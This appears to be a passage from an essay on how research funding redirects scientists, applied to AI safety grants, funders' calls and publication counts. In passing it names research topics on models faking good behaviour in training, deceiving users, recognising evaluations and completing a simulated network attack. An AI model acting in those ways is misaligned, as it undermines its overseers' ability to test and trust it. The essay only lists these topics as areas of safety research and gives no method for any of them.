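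Moving anyone else was expensive. According to the abstract of the 2018 working paper, reprinted in *The elasticity of science* (2018) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, a change of one standard deviation requires four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. That implies a scientist who would take a familiar project for about $333,000 a year needs about $1.33 million a year to take the less familiar one. A funder with $30 million a year could support 90 scientists on familiar projects or 22 on less familiar ones.

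Myers uses an example to show how much extra funding a scientist would want for even a small change of topic. A virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A close next project would be a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, and a project at the average distance would be a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. The virologist would want roughly a fourfold increase in expected funding to choose the HIV-like virus over dengue. Expected funding is the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so better odds could supply part of the increase. The NIH offered far less than that, with targeted grants in their first year only about 9% larger than ordinary ones in the same research area.

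The estimate could be too high. NIH staff said they used calls to fill gaps, and Thomas Insel, who ran the agency's mental health institute, wrote that he wanted to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected". If scientists dislike those topics and the NIH offers more money for them, scientists will seem less responsive to money than they are. Congress may bias the estimate in the opposite direction, since it tends to ask for research on diseases with effective lobbies and good scientific prospects.

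Myers found that the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, so paying people to change topic may still be worth the extra cost.

### What applicants do afterwards

Grant applications show only what scientists promise to study. In *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, Mancuso and Broström (2023) looked at what scientists published after 21 funding calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research between 2011 and 2018. They matched winners and rejected applicants with scientists in the same fields who had not applied, and used software to measure how closely each person's papers resembled the text of the call, before and after it.

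Applicants moved towards the topic of the call more than non-applicants did. But winners did not move faster than rejected applicants by a statistically significant margin. Differences in how much the two groups published did not explain this.

Mancuso and Broström's explanation is that writing a proposal gives scientists ideas and collaborators, which they keep even if they don't win a grant. Some then find money elsewhere or do a cheaper version of the project. If so, the call redirected research even though the grants added little. Applicants may also have already been moving towards the call's topic, which matching them on past work can't fully rule out. Relabeling could contribute too, since a scientist who adopted only the call's vocabulary would appear to have changed topics.

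Whichever explanation is right, funders should be careful about taking credit for everything their grantees publish on a chosen topic. The best comparison is with rejected applicants, and in Sweden many of them also moved toward the topic without getting a grant.

When funding actually changes what scientists study, the change can also fade. Mancuso and Broström cite another finding by Myers, that scientists who won targeted NIH grants at first published work close to the call but drifted away from it within a few years.

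### The pivot penalty

Scientists may have good reason to demand so much money to change topics. In *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), Ryan Hill and colleagues studied millions of papers and patents and found that the further researchers moved from their previous work, the less impact their new work had.

The pivot measure for papers compares the journals cited in a researcher's new paper with those cited in their earlier papers. Suppose the earlier papers cite journal A 80 times and journal B 60 times, and the new paper cites B 30 times and a new journal, C, 40 times. Treat each set of counts as an arrow, (80, 60, 0) and (0, 30, 40). The cosine of the angle between them is 60 × 30 divided by the product of the arrows' lengths, 100 × 50, or 0.36. The size of the pivot is one minus this, or 0.64. It ranges from 0, when the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions,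 to 1, when it cites none of the old journals.

Hill and colleagues called a paper high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. About 7.4% of the papers with the smallest pivots were high-impact, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. The penalty for large pivots has grown over the past five decades. It also appears in research on Covid-19, where the demand for new work was obvious and scientists came from many other subjects.

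People who choose to pivot may differ from those who stay, perhaps because their old work was failing. The Covid-19 evidence partly addresses this, because the pandemic gave successful scientists a reason to move too. Newcomers may also get fewer citations for equally good work because few people in the new field know them. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review of the research under its earlier title, praises the data but argues that the benefits of pivoting needed more attention. The reviewer suggests that the timing of rewards and changes in journals' preferences might explain part of the pattern, and questions the use of journals instead of fields.

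Citations measure the attention a paper gets from other researchers. The first people to study a neglected question have few colleagues to cite them, so the citation penalty partly reflects how scientists distribute credit. Losing citations still hurts a researcher's chances of getting a job or a grant.

Changing fields seems to do less harm early in a career. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examined people who applied for doctorates outside the discipline they had trained in. Depending on the statistical model, the average switcher's chance of admission was 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points lower than a non-switcher's. Among those who enrolled, a move of average size was associated with a graduation rate about 11% lower, with a plausible range of 1% to 19%. But students who had moved further from their original discipline published as many early papers, and those papers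 were cited as often. Admissions committees had already rejected some of the weaker switchers, so the results for enrolled students may understate the disadvantages of switching. A doctorate also trains students in the new subject, whereas a professor who changes fields usually has to learn it while running a laboratory.

### Patient funding and new directions

The NIH studies concern money for topics the funder chose. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American foundation, instead picks biologists and lets them decide what to study. It appoints them for several years at a time and tolerates early failure. NIH grants usually pay for a defined project, with shorter review cycles and little tolerance for failure.

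*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists. Because HHMI selects people who are already outstanding, the economists drew their comparison group from scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, and gave the most weight to those whose records made them look like probable HHMI appointees. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the date of appointment, which cancels out any fixed difference between the groups.

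After their appointments, HHMI investigators published 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations than the comparison group would predict. They also moved into newer lines of research and published 35% more papers that did worse than their own least-cited earlier work. The investigators seem to have taken bigger risks, because if HHMI had simply picked people who were about to become more successful, there would be no obvious reason for their number of failures to rise as well.

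HHMI appointments bring money and prestige as well as time, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered. It also covers a small elite who had already shown they could choose good problems. Azoulay emphasized patience, telling MIT News that "the researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished".

In the earlier example of grant renewals, less frequent review changed only who stayed in the field. The HHMI evidence suggests that it also changes what people attempt. But HHMI investigators chose their own directions, so a funder could not count on them to pick a particular neglected problem.

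### Searching under the streetlight

Wentworth's charge of streetlighting assumes that visible progress on one problem draws people away from better ones. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen even if everyone is rational and the available information is correct.

In one example, five researchers each choose a project in two rounds, and everyone sees the results of the first round before choosing again. They all know that one project yields 6. Any other project has a 70% chance of yielding 0, a 10% chance of 6 and a 20% chance of 15, for an average of 3.6. A researcher who explores an unknown project in the first round therefore gives up 2.4 on average. Finding a 15 would add 9 in the second round, so a 20% chance of finding one is worth 1.8, which leaves the researcher 0.6 worse off on average for exploring.

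Exploring is worthwhile for the group, since all five could switch to the better project. Their combined gain is 9 on average, against a loss of 2.4. But everyone would rather let someone else explore, so nobody does, and each ends up with 12. If they had known nothing about the first project, they would have spread out across five unknown ones and averaged about 14.6.

This result depends on the odds and on the number of researchers. Suppose an unknown project had only a 5% chance of yielding 15, and an 85% chance of yielding nothing. Exploring it would then mean losing 4.65 to bring the five researchers a combined 2.25, so they would be right to stay with the known project. A similar argument is used to defend working on tractable problems. If 100 people could use the result, the combined gain would be 45, and exploring would be worthwhile even at those poor odds, though the person doing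 it would still gain very little. A larger field therefore has more reason to pay some people to try unlikely ideas, even though its members have no more reason to volunteer.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model on 180 people, mostly students, in an online game. Groups of five searched five mountains for gems, playing 720 rounds in total. Each mountain had a 60% chance of hiding a topaz (the least valuable gem), a 20% chance of a ruby and a 20% chance of a diamond. In some rounds the players started with no information, and in others they saw what one mountain contained.

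| In the main version of the game | No information | One ruby shown |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unknown mountains explored | 83% | 45% |
| Diamond found, when there was one | 100% | 46% |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 73% | 68% |

Earnings fell much less than discoveries because a guaranteed ruby is worth a good deal. Showing players a topaz made no clear difference. The streetlight effect weakened when the experimenters limited how many players could profit from the same mountain, and it disappeared when only the first player to choose a mountain could profit from it.

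The same researchers looked for the effect in searches for disease-causing genes. Scientists had a moderately promising candidate gene for Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, by 1982 but did not find the real cause until 1999. Early studies of Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, produced only weak leads. Scientists searched more widely and found the gene in 1991.

Among thousands of diseases, those with a moderately promising gene by 2000 were about 11 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough by 2019 than those with only weak leads. The gap was about 17 points for diseases with few researchers (the paper's abstract gives 16), and there was no clear effect where many researchers competed.

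Scientists may have started with convenient genes for reasons that also affected their later success. To address this, Hoelzemann and colleagues used the fact that genes with a counterpart in laboratory mice are cheaper to study, so scientists tend to study them first. More of these genes happen to be moderately promising for some diseases than for others. This method gives a much larger effect of 60 points, but the comparison includes diseases whose breakthrough had already happened by 2000. That probably inflates the result, so the 11-point estimate is safer.

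The score that classifies a gene as weak, moderate or strong depends partly on how many sources support it, so a gene can score well because it received a lot of attention. The laboratory game avoids this problem because the experimenters set the value of each gem.

Exploring a mountain always showed every player what it contained, but work on hard problems in AI safety can end without a clear answer. Someone who spends two years on a theory of alignment may not know at the end whether it works. The attempt then gives colleagues less to build on, which makes it less valuable to the field and to the person who made it.

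### Who supplies a sudden increase

If it takes a lot of money to get scientists to change topic, funding that arrives quickly will mostly go to people whose work is already close to AI safety. Some already do the work under another name and can publish it as AI safety research almost at once. Others work on related questions and can adapt an existing project. Students have less to give up than established scientists, although they need time to train. Senior experts in distant fields will likely come last and take the most money to attract.

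So when the number of papers labelled "AI safety" jumps within a year or two of a funding increase, the cause is more likely to be relabeling, researchers moving from nearby fields, or newcomers than experts moving from distant fields. Reference lists could help distinguish these explanations, because an author who changes only the title and abstract will probably keep citing the same work and so score close to zero on a measure like Hill's.

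The amount of money needed to get scientists to change topics varies. Myers estimated it for typical scientists and typical funding calls. The same money should produce more real redirection toward topics that come with a standardized package of theory and methods, as oncogenes did, than toward topics without one.

### Machine learning

Myers's estimate probably overstates how hard it is for machine learning researchers to change topics. A single piece of equipment in a biomedical laboratory can cost more than $100,000. But in machine learning, someone who studies image classifiers and someone who studies deception in language models can use the same programming tools and rent the same computers. Many experiments need only an existing model and a new set of prompts. AI agents now write much of the code, so a researcher can try an unfamiliar method without spending months learning to implement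 it.

Nobody seems to have estimated an equivalent of Myers's fourfold increase for machine learning. Pay may matter more than equipment, because a researcher at an AI company might have to give up a large salary to take a grant, though one whose employer also does safety work could change topic and keep the salary.

If researchers can switch topics easily, it is more plausible that growth in AI safety includes a good deal of real redirection, even from people who worked on fairly distant topics. But easy switching also makes redirection harder to distinguish from relabeling. When the same experiment can serve as a paper on robustness, safety or product quality, the two may differ by only a few weeks of work. Tracking which journals researchers publish in would help little, since machine learning researchers present work on very different topics at the same few conferences. It would be better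 to compare the questions they study and the experiments they run.

AI also speeds up some kinds of research more than others. It can write the code for a new jailbreak test in an afternoon because the researcher knows what the test should do. On a hard problem, much of the difficulty is deciding what would count as progress, and faster coding doesn't remove it. AI can help with theory too, especially once someone has stated a problem precisely, but many hard alignment problems haven't reached that stage. If AI makes testing ten times faster and work on vague theoretical problems only twice as fast, researchers have more reason than before to choose testing.

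AI could also directly affect which topics scientists choose. Hoelzemann and colleagues warn that systems trained on uneven records of past research may steer scientists back towards topics that others have already studied. They add that AI can have the opposite effect when it covers a whole field evenly, as AlphaFold did by predicting the structures of proteins that few biologists had examined.

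## What grant records and calls for proposals show

AI safety has no equivalent of the NIH's records of who applied for money and who got it. Each funder either publishes its own list of grants, with its own categories, or publishes none, so anyone who wants to know how much a topic received has to piece the figures together.

### Money by topic

In 2026 one compiler tried to document the field's whole history in a dataset. It lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as the founding of an organisation, an influential paper or a grant. Each entry has a year, an organisation, a research topic, a source and a rating of the compiler's confidence. Seventy-nine entries are grants or public budgets, totalling $763.6 million. The compiler keeps funders' yearly totals separate from this sum, because adding them would count the same dollars twice, and excludes $268.5 million of venture capital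 in safety and security start-ups, because those investors expect a return.

Field-building received $326.1 million, or 43% of the itemised money. Evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it tends to behave, received $96.7 million, and interpretability received about $1 million. Another $83.6 million has no specific topic. The remaining $256 million went to governance, robustness, AI control (limiting the damage an untrustworthy model could do) and everything else.

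Nearly all the money for evaluations dates from 2024 and 2025, and none from before 2024. The individual entries cast doubt on whether there was a rush of money towards a topic whose results are easy to show, although the dates suggest one.

| Source of the evaluations money | $ million | What the entry is |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's AI safety institute | 36.5 | Budget for five years |
| Australia's AI safety institute | 19.7 | Budget for four years |
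| US AI Safety Institute | 10.0 | Government funding |
| EU AI Office | 9.8 | Government funding |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10.0 | A grant programme |
| AI Safety Fund, run by an industry body | 9.2 | Two rounds of grants |
| Open Philanthropy | 1.5 | One grant |

More than three quarters of the total is government money, and the two largest entries are the entire budgets of new institutes. Those budgets cover four or five years, so part of the jump in 2024 and 2025 is money that has not yet been spent. Not all of the money pays for evaluations, since Canada's and Australia's institutes both back the Alignment Project, the British-led fund for research on alignment and control.

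The compiler treated Britain differently, counting the £100 million (about $125 million) that launched its AI Security Institute as field-building, although the institute is best known for testing models. Moving that entry to evaluations would raise that category to about $222 million and cut field-building to about $201 million, making evaluations the larger category. The entry is six times as large as all the non-government grants in the table combined.

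The dataset contains no company salaries. This matters a great deal for interpretability, since Anthropic and other companies do much of that research in-house.

There is a larger gap in the data on the field's main funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The dataset itemises $176.8 million of its grants for the whole period and separately lists yearly totals that add up to about $304.5 million. The yearly totals stop at 2024 because the compiler was waiting for an annual total that the funder had not published. Manifund counts $409 million from the funder in 2025 alone, so the topic shares leave out the largest donor's largest completed year. Adding that amount would bring the total to about $1.17 billion. The share going to evaluations would then be between 8%, if they received none of the added money, and 43%, if they received all of it.

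The same gap undermines the compiler's conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The government entries total $339 million, much of it in multi-year budgets, which is less than Coefficient gave in one year.

Coefficient's public grant list does little to narrow the range, because Open Philanthropy sorted its grants by broad cause, not research topic. Of 25 grants on the list in July 2025, two came under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". One gave the University of California, Berkeley, $2.6 million for computing power for unspecified safety research. The other gave the University of Texas at Austin $1.65 million to study AI safety and computational complexity theory, which asks how much computation different problems require. That grant is larger than the dataset's total for interpretability over two decades. Open Philanthropy put a summer programme on transformative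 AI and an AI safety conference under another heading, capacity building. Anyone adding up the grants by topic would have to read every title and often the proposal too, and would still miss grants that Coefficient has not listed, such as the $160 million for Resolution, which is more than the dataset's total for evaluations.

### Whether agent foundations faded

The compiler also concludes that agent foundations, the mathematical theory that Ngo prefers, has faded. The only event listed on the topic after 2021 is MIRI's decision in 2024 to move from technical research to communications and policy.

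Event counts depend partly on how thoroughly the compiler searched, as the compiler admits. That bias strengthens the finding here, because the compiler searched recent years more thoroughly than early ones and still found almost nothing. However, agent foundations received more money per paper than the average topic in the dataset, which doesn't fit the idea that donors deprived it of funding.

The dataset also leaves out some recent public money for this kind of theory. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) was set up to fund speculative research, and its *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 projects with budgets of up to £500,000 each. They include Vanessa Kosoy's attempt to build a theory of alignment from the mathematics of learning, and a project by Dovetail Research, an agent foundations group. Another project aims to formalise the problem of eliciting latent knowledge,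 which Wentworth's invented researcher Alice gave up on. Together the 15 projects can cost at most £7.5 million, under 1% of what Coefficient expects to give in 2026. ARIA's larger programme, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million and, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, employs specialists in category theory and formal verification, which are both highly mathematical.

The field lost effort when MIRI left technical research, but other groups have since found funding for similar work. The grant records can't show whether more or fewer people now do this work.

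### What the calls invite

Calls for proposals are better evidence of what funders want, because funders write them before anyone applies. Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million over five months in *A Call for AI Safety Research*, published early in 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project that July and explained its rules in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences invited proposals on the science of trustworthy AI, and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, offered free use of its model-training service in *Announcing Safety Research Grants*.

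| Call | Size of grant | Is theory eligible? | What applicants must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | $50,000 to $5 million | Yes, with a high bar for the most open-ended topics | A 300-word outline, then research plans, a timeline and a budget |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | £50,000 to £1 million | Yes, and it comes first in the list of topics | Clear outputs and a timeline, then regular reports on milestones |
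| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Up to $5 million or more | Yes, if the methods are concrete | Specific experiments or analyses, and what a failure would teach |
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2026 | Up to $50,000 in credits | Not excluded, but the credits only pay for work on models | A safety project that the credits would speed up |

Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas and starred eight that it especially wanted, including jailbreaks, stress tests of systems for controlling untrustworthy models, and experiments on whether a model fakes good behaviour during training. It marked three others with a dagger to show that they had a high bar: model designs that are easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. It encouraged anyone considering several areas to avoid these three.

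The last two are close to what Wentworth and Dai think the field neglects. In this call, the field's biggest funder told applicants to choose something else if they could. None of the other calls contains such direct evidence of steering applicants away from hard problems.

Yet Open Philanthropy also argued for fundamental research in the same call. It expected many current techniques to fail once AI can outsmart its overseers, and thought solving this would require a more principled theory of how AI systems behave. It accepted theoretical proposals on why training produces one solution and not another that fits the data equally well, and set no special bar for them. It also starred the problem of estimating how often a model will do something too rare to find by sampling, which needs a good deal of theory. If a model misbehaves on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only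 a 0.1% chance of catching it. The problem is difficult, but a researcher can state it precisely and check an answer on a small model, neither of which is possible for a new approach to aligning superintelligence. Open Philanthropy seems to have cared more about whether a problem was well defined than whether the work was theoretical.

Open Philanthropy said the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and was not meant to rank topics by importance. A high bar also makes sense if most proposals on a topic are poor, and the funder described reasoning about superhuman AI as extremely challenging. Someone would need to read the rejected applications to tell whether it was being careful or turning away good work.

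Coefficient's technical staff still assess projects for importance, neglectedness and tractability. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, offers a placement with them. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, the trainee applies these criteria to possible projects and pitches neglected work to potential grantees. A hard problem will usually do well on the first two criteria and badly on the third, so its chances depend on how much weight the grantmaker gives to tractability.

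The 2025 call also made relabeling and redirection easy. Open Philanthropy wanted applications even from people who had barely thought about the topics. It suggested that AI researchers search the detailed descriptions for keywords related to their own interests, and warned that it might ask them to connect their proposals to its concerns about misaligned AI. An applicant who followed this advice would find the listed topic closest to their existing work and explain why it mattered for safety. Myers's results suggest that most applicants to any call do something similar. Some applicants would run new experiments as a result, while others would only write a new introduction.

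A funder can also select people by criteria that don't appear in its calls for proposals. Critics on the field's forums have complained that Open Philanthropy avoided anyone it considered a risk to its reputation, including several founders of the field. One person replied that Open Philanthropy had only two technical grantmakers and few exciting projects to choose from. Either problem would leave some theorists without money, but hiring more grantmakers would fix only the staff shortage.

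### A call designed around neglected topics

UK AISI took almost the opposite approach to choosing topics. It said when introducing the Alignment Project that it had deliberately focused on areas that the safety community underrates. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists 11 areas, starting with information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, and economics and game theory. Interpretability, benchmarks and AI control appear only near the end. One early reader, in *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, found the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad".

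Part of the reason is security, because a proof can cover inputs that nobody has thought to test. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who advises the project, told UK AISI that provable guarantees are fundamental because AI is an attractive target for attackers.

The rules, however, reward progress that a reviewer can see. Applicants must give their deliverables and a timeline, and one of the five criteria is whether the project has "clear, tangible outputs" and a way for others to use the findings. UK AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers submit reports on their milestones. Theorists can set milestones too, such as proving a theorem for a simple case, but someone who expects to spend a year working out which question to ask would struggle to fill in the form. Payment in arrears also suits a university better than a new group with no savings, although UK AISI may pay in advance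 in exceptional cases.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that its call drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13. If theory gets little money elsewhere, a lack of willing applicants is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason, though the number of applications doesn't measure their quality.

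Three of the winning projects show how hard it can be to distinguish relabeling from redirection:

- LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build a safer kind of AI, is working on a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Safety was the purpose from the start, so this is neither relabeling nor redirection.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. One of their questions is how to use an AI system's ability to forget, which people can't do on command. They are bringing old methods to a new question, which counts as redirection.
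- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method that Silverstein had helped to develop, in the hope that it will make the results of training more predictable. They will also examine whether a related technical change makes training faster and improves performance.

The Stanford project could count as relabeling, redirection or capabilities research, depending on which of its experiments turns out to matter. Its work on steering models towards aligned solutions is new, and its work on speed would interest any AI company. In a related empirical project, the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen won a grant that pays five researchers for two years to study whether models can tell when someone is testing them.

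When UK AISI announced the winners, it said a second round would open in the summer of 2026. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Scientists have good reason to be slow to change subjects for a two-year alignment grant if they can't count on a second one from the same source. Those who only relabeled their work have much less to lose.

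### Newer calls

Schmidt Sciences names four common faults in the proposals it rejects: they lack a central focus, propose a benchmark without a credible argument that it measures what it should, describe their methods vaguely ("we will explore"), or don't explain what success would lead to and what the applicants would learn from failure. The rule about benchmarks discourages easy research that only looks useful, and the question about failure gives risky projects a way to earn credit. But the rule about vague methods discourages work on hard problems, because researchers often lack a method for them. Schmidt Sciences does say it is most interested in ambitious proposals that would change what the field believes is possible.

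In *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, Schmidt Sciences also calls for more experiments on amplified oversight, which covers methods, such as debate, for people or weaker AI systems to supervise AI that is better than they are at a task. It says that most work on these methods has been theoretical, but that models are now capable enough for researchers to study them in practice. Debate was always meant for AI that outperforms its judges, so researchers couldn't test it realistically until such AI existed. Moving from theory to experiment can be a good decision when the experiment has only just become possible, though Wentworth might see this shift as more streetlighting.

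Schmidt Sciences also ran a separate pilot in 2026, advertised as *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, which offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for new ways to detect and reduce deception by models. One project at the upper limit would equal the dataset's total for interpretability, so that total may soon be out of date.

Other new calls select applicants by the kind of help they offer. Thinking Machines Lab suggests topics such as training a model to be better at defending computers than at attacking them, and offers credits that are useful for retraining a model but don't help someone working on a proof. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, computing power and office space, but gives priority to projects that rely heavily on AI and whose members will work in person in San Francisco or Berlin. Drexler co-founded the institute to promote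 molecular manufacturing, and it now funds AI safety as well. In the governance field, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* set aside about $10 million for research on what countries other than the United States and China can do, which gave theorists no reason to apply. An existing governance group could apply in under an hour.

### Designs for work that is hard to judge

Some funders have changed how they choose grants, hoping to support good work that a committee would turn down. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process, several evaluators read the applications and estimate how valuable the next dollar would be to each project. That value usually falls as a project receives more. Software then simulates how each evaluator would spend a share of the budget, given what the others have already allocated. The evaluators discuss the results and revise their estimates,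 and the donors then decide how much of their money to distribute according to each evaluator's judgment.

A simplified example shows why this can help unusual projects. Suppose there is $3 million to spend, and four projects that need $1 million each. Three evaluators score them out of ten:

| Project | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | 9 | 1 | 1 | 3.7 |
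| Jailbreak tests | 5 | 8 | 7 | 6.7 |
| Monitoring tools | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7.0 |
| A new benchmark | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5.3 |

A committee that goes by the average score would fund the bottom three and reject the theory. If each evaluator instead gives $1 million to their favourite project, the theory gets funded but the benchmark doesn't. A project then needs only one enthusiastic evaluator, who may be mistaken, so this method will fund more bad projects as well as more good ones that others fail to recognise. It doesn't help a project that no evaluator understands, and the donors could still defeat its purpose by giving evaluator 1 a tiny share of the money.

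Lightcone Commons, which started in 2026, uses the same process but aims to take less of everyone's time and to run four rounds a year. Its first recommendations were due in October, so its grants have not had time to produce research. More frequent rounds help people who can't wait a year for an answer. They could hurt work on hard problems if grantees had to return with results every few months, as in the earlier example of renewals. The funders can avoid this by holding frequent rounds but funding each project for several years.

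In regranting, a donor gives an individual a budget and lets them spend it without a committee's approval. Manifund does this in public and can pay within days. The resulting grants are much smaller than those of large foundations. By the counts in Manifund's bulletin, its 234 grants in 2025 averaged about $26,000, compared with about $390,000 for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 89 grants and $1.8 million for the 226 grants on Coefficient's public lists.

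Early money from regrantors kept Timaeus, a theoretical project, going until a larger funder could judge it. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how abilities form inside a model during training. It began in 2023 with about $140,000 from regrantors on Manifund, when few people in the field had heard of the idea. ARIA now funds its work on AI agents. However, this example was chosen in hindsight because it succeeded, and the regrantors' failures are harder to find.

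EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of many small donors, is launching a Transformative AI Fund for early-stage projects. It predicts that "most of these grants will yield no or modest returns", with an occasional large success making up for the rest. A funder would need to reason this way to back a hard problem with a 10% chance of a result. However, the fund also aims to move fast and help new organisations grow, and those organisations could work on easy problems.

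Little evidence shows that any of these designs changes which topics get money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has given to many topics, but so has Open Philanthropy, which uses ordinary grantmakers. A fair test would send the same applications to a committee and to independent regrantors, then compare the funded projects after five years. The best evidence so far is indirect and comes from the HHMI biologists, who already had outstanding records, whereas regrantors often back beginners. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons together also expect to give far less in 2026 than Coefficient does.

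### When the word "safety" disappears

In 2025 two governments removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Officials may drop a label when it becomes a political liability, much as scientists may adopt one when it brings funding. The institutes' work may or may not change with the name.

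Britain's AI Security Institute continued most of its earlier work after dropping "safety" from its name. The government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which scholars of AI ethics could reasonably count as a loss, and it set up a team to study criminal uses of AI. But the institute kept testing models for dangerous abilities, and it launched the Alignment Project five months after the name change. Its officials also kept using the word "safety". The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes the project as work on "safety, security, and human control". In UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches challenge fund*, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, describes alignment and human oversight as open questions in "technical AI safety".

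The dataset's compiler thinks the new name marked a real change, and cites the institute's work on hacking. In April 2026 the institute found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, which no earlier model had done. The institute certainly gave hacking more attention, but it had tested models' hacking skills before the name change, and any competent tester would have done more of this as models improved. The same concern about security may have led to both the new name and the new emphasis, without one causing the other.

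UK AISI's challenge fund offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project and asked for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Most of the other calls have no such rule. It bears on relabeling because a scientist who planned to do the same experiments anyway would have to admit it or lie. The rule is hard to enforce, since only the applicants know their plans, and the Swedish study found that even rejected applicants moved towards a call's topic. Still, UK AISI could check it at little cost by asking unsuccessful applicants a year later what they went on to do.

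The American changes went further. The new centre's tasks include measuring security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and assessing AI systems from rival countries. It has since published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Testing for dangerous abilities therefore continued, and more of it focused on foreign competitors.

A few months before the renaming, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the centre, sent a new cooperative research agreement to the universities, companies and nonprofits that work with it on AI. In the earlier version, the institute asked members to contribute skills in AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness. The new one left out all three terms and prioritised economic competitiveness and reducing "ideological bias".

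The partnership agreements govern how members work with the government but don't pay for their research. A university laboratory that tested models for dangerous abilities could keep the same staff and experiments and describe the work as security research. Fairness researchers had fewer options, because the new terms dropped both their subject and its name. Comparing their papers from before and after March 2025 would show whether they changed topic, left the partnership or renamed their work.

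## What publication counts show

Most AI safety papers are public, unlike rejected grant applications, so anyone with access to a database can count them. Different counts range from a few thousand papers to more than 50,000.

### How fast the papers have multiplied

The compiler who listed the field's grants also searched arXiv, where most AI researchers post their papers, for phrases specific to AI safety. The search found 351 distinct papers from 2021 and 3,813 from 2025, almost eleven times as many.

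AI research as a whole grew over the same years. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives a baseline from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. It uses a language model to sort all 55,794 papers the conferences had accepted since 2019 into safety, reliability, ethics and general capabilities, based on their titles and abstracts.

| Year | arXiv papers matching safety phrases | All papers accepted at the three conferences | Safety papers among them | Safety share |
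|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 427 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 890 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% |

The conferences accepted 2.6 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2021, but 24 times as many safety papers, so the general growth of AI research explains only a small part of the rise. The 24-fold figure is imprecise because there were only 31 safety papers in 2021, and a few borderline classifications would change it a lot. Safety papers' share of all accepted papers is a steadier measure, and it reached 8.3% in 2026, before NeurIPS had met.

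The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a much broader definition of safety research. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. The yearly number roughly quadrupled, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, also put the share at 2% for 2017 to 2022. By this definition, safety research grew only about as fast as AI research as a whole.

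ETO's totals stop just before the steepest part of the rise, so they can't show whether the share has increased since. The country tables in ETO's *AI safety* go a year further and show that American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, the slowest growth among the ten most productive countries. China's grew by 365% and India's by 1,481%. Most of the large philanthropic funders of AI safety are American, so their money probably did little to raise the broad count, although the United States started from a higher base and some of its funders' grants go abroad. Over the same five years, the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose from 9 to 370.

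### What the searches catch

ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. That includes explaining a model's decisions, removing bias, and coping with noisy data. A paper on keeping a car's cameras reliable in fog could qualify even if its authors did not know about alignment research. The ten companies with the most articles include Bosch, the German engineering company, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

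To apply the definition to millions of articles, ETO's staff labelled a sample by hand, wrote rules that picked out similar articles, and trained a classifier on the results. Most of the rules used keywords, but the staff also considered other clues, such as the year of publication. A rule that treats recent papers as more likely to concern safety would itself produce some of the growth in the count.

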